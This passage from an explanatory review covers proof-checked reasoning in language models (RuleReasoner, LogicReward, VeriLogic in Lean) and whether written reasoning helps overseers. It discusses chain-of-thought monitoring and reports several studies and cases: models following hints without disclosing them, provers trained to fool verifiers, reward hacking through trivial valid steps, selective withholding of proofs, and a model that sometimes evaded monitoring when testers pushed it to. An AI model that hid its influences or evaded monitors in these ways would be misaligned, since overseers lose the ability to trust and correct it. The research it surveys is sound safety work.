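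Other choices favoured the solver. The translation prompt contained three worked examples, while the chain-of-thought prompt had none. It also included advice about ProverQA's wording, such as not creating a separate predicate for being a writer when a rule mentions "a writer". The same advice about snakes would have removed one obstacle in the problem about Forest. All the problems also used simple, unambiguous sentences. Wang and colleagues leave open which approach would be hindered more by the nested clauses and unclear references of ordinary prose.

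## VeriLogic and Lean proofs: single models trained or tested against a proof checker

A fixed program of separate calls is one way to get a checkable proof. Another, which would not need modules, is to have a single model do all the reasoning and run a proof checker on its output, either during training or afterwards.

### RuleReasoner: training on answers alone

*RuleReasoner* (Liu, Li and Zheng, 2025) trained a model on rule-based problems without a proof checker. The training started from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B-Base and used about 28,600 problems from eight datasets, including ProofWriter, PrOntoQA, FOLIO and AR-LSAT (puzzles from the American law school admission test). The reward is +1 if the final answer matches the answer key and −1 if it doesn't.

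The datasets differ in difficulty, so a fixed mixture would spend much of the training on problems that the model already solves. RuleReasoner therefore changes the mixture after every training step. For each dataset, it keeps a running average of past rewards, *r*, and calculates a weight:

*w* = exp((1 − *r*) / 0.5) + 0.1

Each dataset's share of the next batch is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A dataset with an average reward of 0.9 gets a weight of about 1.32, and one with an average reward of 0.1 gets about 6.15. If these were the only two, the harder one would supply 82% of the next batch.

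On three test sets outside the training data, the model averaged 81.7%, compared with 75.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. The untrained base model scored 14.2%, so most of the improvement came from training rather than sampling.

Liu and colleagues report that the model also beat OpenAI's o1. It averaged 84.0% on the eight familiar datasets, compared with 79.9% for o1. On the three unfamiliar datasets, it led by 10.4 points in the main results, although the paper's introduction gives the lead as 14 points.

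RuleReasoner's lead over o1 on familiar tasks depends on one small dataset, CLUTRR, which asks how two family members are related. It has only 67 test questions. RuleReasoner got 95.5% of them right and o1 got 52.2%. Without CLUTRR, o1 would be slightly ahead, with an average of 83.9% against 82.4%. On AR-LSAT, o1 scored 98.0% and RuleReasoner 46.8%. RuleReasoner was also trained on thousands of problems with the same conventions, while o1 had only a prompt.

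Some other scores suggest the set-up did not suit every reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 40% on PrOntoQA and 27% on ProofWriter, although it scored at least 91.7% in every test McGinness and Baumgartner ran on their PrOntoQA problems. The paper gives an output limit of 2,048 tokens. If that limit applied to R1, it would often have cut the model off before it answered, as happened in the tests by Beiser and colleagues.

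One of the supposedly unfamiliar tasks, from a collection called BIG-Bench Hard, asks the model to put objects in order from a few clues, and so does one of the training datasets. RuleReasoner scored 99.6% on the BIG-Bench Hard task, compared with 76.6% on ProverQA and 68.9% on a harder collection of puzzles. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 had seen BIG-Bench Hard before.

The results show that a small model can become very accurate on a narrow range of problems by training on answers alone. Liu and colleagues include several traces with sound proofs, but they do not measure how often the steps are valid.

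### LogicReward: scoring the steps as well

Xu, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *LogicReward*, used a proof checker called Isabelle to score each step. A language model first translates the step into Isabelle's notation. The step's score is the average of two numbers:

- Premise validity measures how closely the premises that the step uses resemble sentences in the problem.
- Logic validity is 1 if Isabelle confirms that the conclusion follows from those premises and 0 if it doesn't. If Isabelle can't read the translation, the score is the model's own confidence in the words of the step.

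Half of the total score comes from the average step score and half from the final answer. Suppose a model cites Fact 2 (Ada is cold) and Rule 2 (things that are both smooth and cold are heavy), concludes that Ada is heavy, and answers "true". The premises are real, so premise validity is 1, but logic validity is 0 because they don't establish that Ada is smooth. The step scores 0.5 and the response 0.75. The correct proof would score close to 1.

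Xu and colleagues used the score to choose training examples. They say the checking is still slow for reinforcement learning, where the score would serve as the reward. They collected eight responses to each of about 6,000 questions, trained a model to imitate the highest-scoring response to each question, and then trained it to prefer that response to the lowest-scoring one.

This raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on eight datasets from 82.3% to 85.5%, two points above OpenAI's o4-mini. In a comparison using Llama 3.1 8B, the method averaged 71.4%, while the same training with a learned step grader averaged 66.0%. But a simple average of the eight scores gives a lead of only about 1.5 points, so the advantage over a learned grader may be small.

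A hand check of 100 correct answers is more relevant here. The share with sound reasoning was 11 points higher than for the original Qwen3-8B and 25 points higher than for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The first comparison is fairer because it uses the same model before and after training. Chance could account for a good part of an 11-point difference in a sample this size, but the result is direct evidence that rewarding valid steps can produce more of them.

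How strict the check is depends on the assumptions the checker receives. People leave obvious things unsaid, such as that a dad is a father, so Xu and colleagues have a language model add unstated assumptions to each step before Isabelle checks it. Their prompt asks only for valid assumptions, but "Ada is smooth" is valid in the original rule base. If the model added it, the invalid step about Ada would pass.

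### What Lean's kernel checks

VeriLogic, a later system, uses Lean, a programming language and proof checker that many mathematicians use. Leaving out the lines that introduce the names, the relevant part of the Ada problem looks like this in Lean:

```
axiom fact1 : Quiet Ada
axiom fact2 : Cold Ada
axiom rule1 : ∀ x, Quiet x → Smooth x
axiom rule2 : ∀ x, Smooth x ∧ Cold x → Heavy x

theorem ada_is_heavy : Heavy Ada :=
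  rule2 Ada ⟨rule1 Ada fact1, fact2⟩
```

The last line is the whole proof. The expression `rule1 Ada fact1` applies Rule 1 to Fact 1 and gives a proof that Ada is smooth. The angle brackets combine this with Fact 2 into a proof that Ada is both smooth and cold, which Rule 2 requires. Lean rejects the invalid version, `rule2 Ada fact2`, because Fact 2 proves only that Ada is cold.

Lean makes this decision with a small program called the kernel. In longer proofs, people and language models usually write commands that make Lean search for some of the steps. These commands can be complicated and may contain bugs, but Lean converts their output into an expression like the one above, and the kernel checks that every rule in it receives exactly what it requires. A reader therefore has to trust only the kernel, not the language model or the search commands.

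Two simple ways to cheat are to write `sorry`, a placeholder that makes Lean accept a step without proof, and to add a convenient new axiom. Both are easy to detect because Lean can list the axioms and placeholders that a proof depends on. VeriLogic's instructions to the model forbid both.

### VeriLogic: three arguments and two proofs

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLogic*, trained Qwen3-8B and two other small models on 5,976 problems that AI tools had already translated into Lean. The model receives the translated premises and a statement, and writes three blocks before its final answer:

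- The positive block considers whether the premises support the statement.
- The negative block considers whether they support its negation.
- The unknown block considers whether they support neither.

Each block gets a verdict of "supported" or "unsupported". In the first two blocks, a "supported" verdict must come with a Lean proof. For "Is Ada heavy?", the model should mark only the positive block "supported" and put the proof there.

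One part of the reward scores the whole response on its final answer and format. The other part scores each block separately. A block earns credit if its verdict agrees with the answer key, if Lean accepts its proof, and if its verdict agrees with both the result of the proof check and the final answer. The unknown block has no proof to check.

This is how the three systems would score two responses that both answer "true", one with the proper proof and one with the proof from cold alone:

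| Reward | Proper proof | Invalid proof |
|---|---|---|
| RuleReasoner: right answer | +1 | +1 |
| LogicReward: total score | About 1 | 0.75 |
| VeriLogic, whole response: right answer | 1 | 1 |
| VeriLogic, whole response: right format | 1 | 1 |
| VeriLogic, positive block: right verdict | 1 | 1 |
| VeriLogic, positive block: Lean accepts the proof | 1 | 0 |
| VeriLogic, positive block: verdict, proof and answer agree | 1 | 0 |

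The difference matters most when a model already gets the answer right. Suppose it writes eight responses to the question about Ada, all ending in "true", but two of them contain the invalid proof. Under an answer-only reward, all eight get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. In VeriLogic, if the three parts of the block's reward count equally, six positive blocks score 3 and two score 1. The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.93, so the valid proofs get an advantage of +0.54 and the invalid ones get −1.62.

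VeriLogic applies each of these block advantages only to the text of its own block. When Chen and colleagues applied them to the whole response instead, average accuracy fell to 90.76%, below the 92.70% the model reached without block rewards.

### How much the proof reward added

Chen and colleagues tested different versions of the system on 1,700 problems from six datasets. The average accuracies for Qwen3-8B, in per cent, were:

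| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Problems in English, no extra training | 80.70 |
| Problems in Lean, no extra training | 90.00 |
| Lean, trained with random rewards | 91.94 |
| Lean, trained with answer and format rewards | 92.70 |
| Lean, trained with block rewards as well | 93.67 |
| Lean, no extra training, proofs repaired at test time | 92.64 |
| Lean, trained with block rewards, proofs repaired at test time | 96.53 |

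The block rewards added about one percentage point, or about 16 of 1,700 problems. Rewarding correct answers beat random rewards by only 0.76 points, so training had a small effect on this model overall. Putting the problems into Lean helped much more.

Repair also added more than the block rewards did. If Lean rejects a proof, the model receives the error message and the unproved goals, and can try up to three more times. VeriLogic outscores LogicReward only with repair. Xu and colleagues' LogicReward model scored 94.70% on the same problems, 1.83 points below the full VeriLogic system but one point above VeriLogic without repair.

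Chen and colleagues do not report how often Lean accepts the model's proofs after each kind of training, which would be the most interesting comparison for a system built around proofs. They do report that repair raised the share of accepted proofs from 42.3% to 76.4%. This shows that error messages help a model fix its proofs, but not that the reward improved its first attempts. The accuracy of 96.53% is also weak evidence about the proofs, because the system uses the model's own verdict when every attempt fails.

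The choice of problems probably raised all the scores. Chen and colleagues kept a problem only if Lean could read its translation and, when the answer was "true" or "false", only if they already had a proof that Lean accepted. This filter removed problems that were hard to translate or prove. Lean also can't confirm an answer of "unknown".

In Hu and colleagues' LogicTrack, a solver checks each reasoning step as soon as the model writes it, and the model rewrites any step that fails before continuing. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on ProofWriter from 54.3% to 79.9%. GPT-5-nano, already at 100%, scored 99.5% with LogicTrack, while its share of unverified steps fell from 24.6% to 21.5%. When a model is already this accurate, a checker is useful only if it improves the proofs, and here the improvement was small.

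### Does checkable reasoning cost accuracy?

Training a model to satisfy a checker could make it worse at finding answers. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) observed this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, which used school mathematics problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, learned in one role to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted and in another to write wrong solutions that fooled it.

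As training continued, people with little time became better at judging the solutions the prover wrote in its helpful role. The prover's accuracy also improved, but less than when it was rewarded only for right answers. Rewarding only right answers gave the highest accuracy but made the solutions harder for people to check.

The newer experiments with solvers have not shown the same drawback. In *Logic-Verified GRPO*, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 8 to 10 points in accuracy on FOLIO and PrOntoQA, whether or not the reward included step checks by Z3. The checks mainly improved calibration, meaning the model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) reports larger gains from its step reward, which beat the best answer-only training by up to 15.43 points on ZebraLogic, a set of grid puzzles, and by up to 11.39 points on AR-LSAT.

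These results don't contradict the earlier one from Kirchner and colleagues, who trained a model to write solutions that would convince a small language model. Convincing it may require extra explanation that doesn't help solve the problem. In a logic puzzle, an early false deduction often ruins the answer, so rewarding valid steps and rewarding right answers mostly favour the same responses. The newer experiments also used mostly small models with much room to improve, and the loss of accuracy could reappear in stronger ones.

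Answer-only training can sometimes also make reasoning easier to check. Yu and colleagues found that, on an advanced geometry task, this training led their model to write out concrete intermediate calculations that affected its answer and could be verified by another model. Answer-only training rewards writing such steps when the model can't do the calculation without them.

Rewarding valid steps also gives a model a new way to cheat. After proving that Ada is smooth, it could add that she is smooth or red, that she is smooth or light, and so on. None of these valid steps brings the proof closer to "heavy". *Rewarding Novel Deductions* addresses this by rewarding a step only if earlier accepted steps do not already imply it. *Rubric as Reward* adds separate scores for whether a response uses the premises and whether its reasoning is complete. Those scores require judgement, so part of the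 reward is again open to the mistakes that a formal checker was supposed to prevent.

### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean's kernel can establish that a formal statement follows from formal premises, but not that the statement or the premises mean the same as the original English. One problem that Chen and colleagues print includes the premise that Elian "either lacks refinement or has good taste". The Lean version uses an "or" that allows both to be true. This makes no difference here, because the other premises imply that Elian does not lack refinement, so he has good taste on either reading. In the ProverQA problem about Michelle, the same choice made the premises contradict each other. The kernel would accept a correct derivation from either translation.

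Lean also does not check whether axioms are consistent, so contradictory premises could lead to wrong results, as they did with Prover9. Chen and colleagues' filter might not catch this, because it required only a readable translation and an accepted proof.

In mathematics, the same problem can arise from a definition. If the formal definition of a prime number accidentally included 1, a Lean proof about primes could be valid and still prove a different theorem from the one its author intended. Someone who understands the subject has to compare the theorem's statement, and the definitions it relies on, with what the author meant. That is usually much less work than checking the proof, particularly if the definitions come from a widely used library.

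Mathematicians also largely agree on which axioms they may use, and a generated rule base supplies its own. Most other subjects have no agreed axioms, so whoever formalises an argument has to decide what to assume. LogicTrack allows a step to rely on background knowledge, such as that a father is a parent, and has a language model judge whether the assumption is acceptable. Few people would object to that assumption, but two parties to a contract may disagree about whether ten days counts as "reasonable notice". Each could write an axiom that settles the matter in their favour, and Lean would accept both proofs.

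## Written reasoning as evidence for human overseers

When Lean accepts a proof, a reader has to trust the checker and the premises, but not the model that wrote the proof. This matters most to overseers, the people who decide whether to act on a system's output. They could have good reason to want proofs even when a single model without proofs gives more right answers.

### The argument for checkable proofs

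The argument rests on three claims:

- Overseers often can't verify an answer directly.
- If the steps of a proof pass a check, overseers can rely on it without trusting its author.
- Free text gives no such assurance.

Suppose a benefits office has 10,000 claims to decide. A single model gets 99% of them right but gives no proofs, so nobody knows which 100 decisions are wrong. Another system gets 95% right, but a checker accepts proofs for 9,300 of its 9,500 right answers and for none of its 500 wrong ones. Staff can act on the 9,300 and decide the other 700 themselves. The less accurate system leads to fewer mistakes if staff get more than 600 of the 700 right.

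The advantage depends on whether the proofs start from correct premises. If 1% of the accepted proofs started from a mistranslated rule and reached a wrong answer, about 93 mistakes would get through. That would remove most of the advantage, even if the staff made no mistakes themselves.

Overseers often can't verify answers directly. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* starts from the same problem, that some decisions by AI systems are difficult to supervise directly. The difficulty depends on the task. Anyone can test a finished sudoku, but an answer such as "Ada is heavy" looks the same whether it is right or wrong. An overseer who already has the rules in formal notation can also run a solver and doesn't need the model's proof.

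The claim about trust holds for the logic but not for the premises, as the mistranslated ProverQA problem about Michelle showed. An overseer who distrusts the author therefore has to get the formal rules from someone else or compare them with the original text.

Free text can provide some assurance if someone checks it, so the claim about it is too strong. LogicGraph's grader showed that a program can check ordinary written steps fairly reliably. Unchecked text provides much less assurance, because right answers often come with invalid steps. A fixed proof format mainly makes the checking easier and more reliable.

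### Valid proofs and true accounts

A valid proof supports its conclusion even if the system wrote it after settling on the answer. Causal faithfulness provides a different assurance, about how the system reached the answer. Neither implies the other. Suppose the prompt for "Is Ada heavy?" may contain a note suggesting the answer "true":

| What led the system to answer "true" | What it wrote | Valid? | Causally faithful? |
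|---|---|---|---|
| It derived "smooth" and then "heavy" | The two-step proof | Yes | Yes |
| It followed the note | The two-step proof | Yes | No |
| It treats everything cold as heavy | "Ada is cold, so she is heavy" | No | Yes |
| It followed the note | "Ada is cold, so she is heavy" | No | No |

Someone who only wants to know whether Ada is heavy can rely on the two-step proof even if the system followed the note. But in that case the proof is misleading about how the system works. If the rule base had not contained the fact that Ada is quiet, the system might still have followed the note and answered "true" without support.

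The system that treats everything cold as heavy has the opposite problem. Its written step accurately shows a faulty rule that someone could correct, though the step doesn't support the answer.

Causal faithfulness matters most when overseers are concerned about what a system is trying to do. A system that favoured one group of applicants could write valid proofs for that group's claims and report that it had found none for everyone else's. The proofs would all pass the checker, which guards against false conclusions but can't detect that the system has withheld true ones.

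### Do reasoning models mention the hints they follow?

One way to test causal faithfulness is to ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, researchers check whether its chain of thought discloses the hint.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether models disclose the hints that change their answers. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed these hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more often, the model disclosed using them less than 2% of the time.

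Young repeated the experiment with 12 reasoning models with public weights. They answered 498 questions from two collections, one covering 57 academic subjects and the other graduate-level science. One kind of hint only rearranged the options and rarely changed an answer. The other five kinds added text to the prompt and led the models to switch to the suggested answer 10,276 times.

Young measured disclosure in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and a separate pipeline searched for telltale phrases, such as a reference to the professor, and passed unclear cases to three other models. The disclosure rates, in per cent, were:

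| Hint | Switched answers | Claude's judgement | Phrase search and three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |
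| All five | 10,276 | 69.7 | 82.6 |

In at least 43% of the professor cases, the pipeline counted the hint as disclosed, but Claude classified the reasoning as not depending on it. A model might mention the professor, appear to work through the question independently, and arrive at the professor's answer. Such reasoning poorly explains what changed the model's answer, but the mention could still alert an overseer.

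Young writes that the ranking of the models is stable across methods, but in the results, which model ranks as most candid depends on the method. Qwen3.5-27B comes seventh by Claude's judgement, with 68.3%, and first by the other method, with 98.9%.

Some of the apparent concealment may also be due to chance. Changing a prompt can change a model's answer even when the hint has no influence, and the model then has nothing to disclose. Rearranging the options produced 186 switches to the target answer. If a similar number of the 650 switches after the "earlier conversation" hint were accidental, they would account for up to 44% of the cases in which Claude found no disclosure. Accidental switches are a smaller problem for hints that changed thousands of answers.

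R1 disclosed 74.8% of the hints when Claude was the judge, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of disclosure. An overseer should therefore not treat any of these percentages as a fixed property of a model.

Reasoning models seem to disclose more than ordinary ones. According to Young, *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) compared three reasoning models, including R1, with ordinary models and found the reasoning models substantially more faithful. That comparison covered only hints that appeal to someone's opinion, and Young tested no ordinary models. Even so, reasoning models have a real advantage here over the models that most older modular systems used, at least when those models wrote an ordinary chain of thought.

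The advantage is much smaller for someone who can't read the chain of thought. A keyword search found references to the hints in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned them in 93% of its chains and none of its answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but brevity probably explains part of it, since the prompt told the models to select one answer.

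Cornish and Rogers (2025), one of the studies that Young cites, tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An undisclosed helpful hint may do no harm if an overseer needs to know whether a conclusion is right. It matters more to someone who wants to know whether the model can solve such puzzles by itself.

Proof checking offers some protection even when a model doesn't disclose that it followed a hint. If the hint pushes the model towards a conclusion that doesn't follow from a rule base, no valid proof of that conclusion exists, so the checker will reject any proof the model writes. The questions in the hint experiments have no such checker, because they test general knowledge as well as reasoning.

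### When the text constrains the answer

Hint experiments look for influences that a model leaves out of its written reasoning. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, asked whether the steps it does write affect its answer. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, changed one step in its reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there.

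In the Ada problem, they might replace "Ada is smooth" with "Ada is not smooth". If the model went on to conclude that nothing makes Ada heavy, the altered step would have affected the answer. If it still answered "true", it would have either ignored the change or noticed and corrected it. These were the shares of continuations that ended in a wrong answer, in per cent:

| Model | School mathematics | Academic subjects | Harder reasoning tasks |
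|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| Qwen 7B trained on R1's outputs | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

Without interference, Gemma solved 86.5% of the mathematics problems, 74.8% of the academic questions and 57.9% of the harder tasks. It therefore followed the altered text more often where it was less capable. The kind of alteration can't explain this, because the same change, altering a number, led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the school mathematics cases but 64.5% of those from a harder set of arithmetic problems.

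The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a random sample, human annotators found that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of cases from the harder reasoning tasks, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The annotators found rates of 15% for academic subjects and zero for school mathematics, so the three categories stayed in the same order.

The Qwen model, which learned from R1, followed the errors far less often than the two ordinary models did. That is an improvement in accuracy, but it leaves unclear whether the answers depended on the written reasoning. The model may have noticed the mistake, which would mean that it was using the text, or it may not have needed the text at all. Jia and Mu could not reliably tell which had happened, because the share of recoveries that the judging model classed as ignoring the change varied enormously with the wording of its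 instructions.

They also describe a dilemma for monitoring. On easy tasks the written reasoning has little bearing on the answer, and on hard tasks the model follows a bad step to a wrong conclusion before a monitor can intervene. The second problem applies to systems that act while they reason. A person who reads a finished proof before acting on it can still find the bad step in time.

The first half is a bigger problem for reasoning-trained models. If the pattern holds for larger models, a problem hard enough that one model relies on its written reasoning may be easy for a better model, whose written reasoning would then be weaker evidence of how it found the answer. But the experiment used only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers inserted the errors themselves, so it is unclear how far the result applies to a frontier model's own reasoning.

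It also doesn't show whether the text matches the computation inside the model. An answer can depend on a written step even if the text leaves out what led the model to produce that step.

### Does a chain of thought explain anything?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a chain of thought isn't enough to explain a model's answer unless someone verifies it. They set out four conditions for a faithful explanation:

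- Causal relevance: changing a written step would affect the answer.
- Causal dependence: the answer depends on the written reasoning and not on some other cause.
- Completeness: the text includes every important influence on the answer.
- Soundness: the steps meet the appropriate standard of correct reasoning, such as logic or law.

Soundness is close to step validity, and the other three concern causal faithfulness. The paper is not quite consistent about how they fit together. It calls all four jointly necessary, but it also accepts that a faithful account may contain unsound steps, since a model can reason badly. The Ada example favours keeping step validity and faithfulness separate, because a record of a bad inference can still be faithful.

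A model's explanation can be sound and still differ greatly from the process that produced its answer. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined something like a table of approximate sums with a calculation. When they asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That method correctly shows that the sum is 95, so the explanation is good enough for checking the arithmetic, but it would mislead an engineer trying to find out why the model sometimes adds wrongly.

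Barez and colleagues also examined 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and estimated that 21.7% relied on it as an account of the model's reasoning, either in their method or in a claim about safety. The share was 40% for medical papers, but there were only 35 of them. GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, so these figures are approximate, but they suggest that many researchers trust written reasoning more than the hint experiments justify.

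The paper describes chains of thought as useful for communication and monitoring, and doesn't recommend abandoning them. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper published by OpenAI, argues further that most practical purposes don't require showing that a chain of thought is faithful. Every observation of a system is partial, including observations of its actions and internal activity, so what matters is whether an observer can use the chain of thought to identify particular behaviour.

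If a model often writes down its intention to cheat, a monitor can catch many cases even if the rest of the text is unreliable. But finding no such remark is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because the model may have left it out. To conclude that a model isn't cheating, an overseer would need a more complete account of its reasoning.

### How far developers rely on written reasoning

OpenAI reports that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends using chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other safety methods and warns that it might be fragile. Training that changes how a model writes could make its reasoning less informative.

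By September 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. It sometimes evaded monitoring when testers pushed it to, but this doesn't show that it would do so unprompted. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI still calls preserving monitorability a core goal, but it concludes that auditors also need methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

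Future model designs could make this more urgent. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly, which allows more computation between written words. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, which might encourage other companies to build models whose reasoning is completely opaque.

Lean checks a proof the same way whether or not overseers can read the reasoning of the model that wrote it. If that reasoning became harder to monitor, overseers could still verify the model's proofs, but they would lose evidence about its aims that correct proofs can't provide.

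OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. Other people can examine each step of a safety case, as they can with a proof, but its premises are mostly test results and its steps are rarely deductions.

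Under the same guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning during training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If they did, a model could learn to write reasoning that scores well but is less useful to a monitor. This rule seems to conflict with systems such as VeriLogic, which reward a model for its written proofs. A developer could avoid most of the conflict by having the model include the proof in its answer and grading only the answer, not the chain of thought. The proof would then support the conclusion, and the chain of thought would remain available for monitoring.

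Written reasoning is only one of the safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes combining monitoring with restricted environments, evidence of aligned behaviour and deployment controls so that a single failure need not lead to harm.

### Objections to the argument, and where it still applies

A single model can also supply a proof, as Gemini 3 Pro did for nearly all the LogicGraph problems, so the argument for checkable proofs does not by itself favour modular systems. An overseer who cares only about whether a proof is valid does not need to know how many model calls produced it.

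Modules can still help with causal faithfulness by restricting what each model call receives, as in Selection-Inference. Each module is itself an opaque language model, but the restriction reduces the number of places where a hidden influence could enter.

False premises are a more serious difficulty. A proof at least lists the premises it uses, while free text can leave them unstated. A person can therefore compare a proof's premises with the records, but this takes work and requires the authority to settle doubtful cases.

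The largest ProLong proofs apply well over a thousand rules, and few people would read one attentively to the end. A program can check the steps, so the reader only has to check the premises and the conclusion, but there may be thousands of premises. Spot checks help little if the proof needs every premise. If one of 1,000 premises is false, someone who checks 100 at random has only a 10% chance of finding it.

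Few consequential judgements are deductions from fixed rules, and this is the objection that most limits the argument. A doctor weighing the risks of an operation, or a company deciding whether a model is safe to release, has to judge uncertain evidence and competing aims. A proof would have to assume the point people disagree about, as it would with "reasonable notice" in a contract.

The argument is strongest where an authority has written down the rules, the relevant facts are on record, and the question is how the rules apply. Examples include eligibility for a benefit and compliance with a policy on expenses or data access. Suppose a housing scheme supports only residents who earn less than a set amount and own no property. A proof of eligibility would cite the claimant's address, income and property records. A refusal could cite the one condition the claimant fails and the record behind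 it, and the claimant could then challenge that record.

How the system reached its decision matters less here, because the rules determine whether the decision is correct. Requiring the system to prove refusals as well as approvals would also make it harder for it to favour one group by withholding proofs from another. If it could prove neither a refusal nor an approval, the claim would go to a member of staff.

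Even rules like these contain terms that need judgement, such as whether two people "live together as a couple". A caseworker could decide that point and record it as a premise under their own name, and the proof would cover only what follows from that premise.
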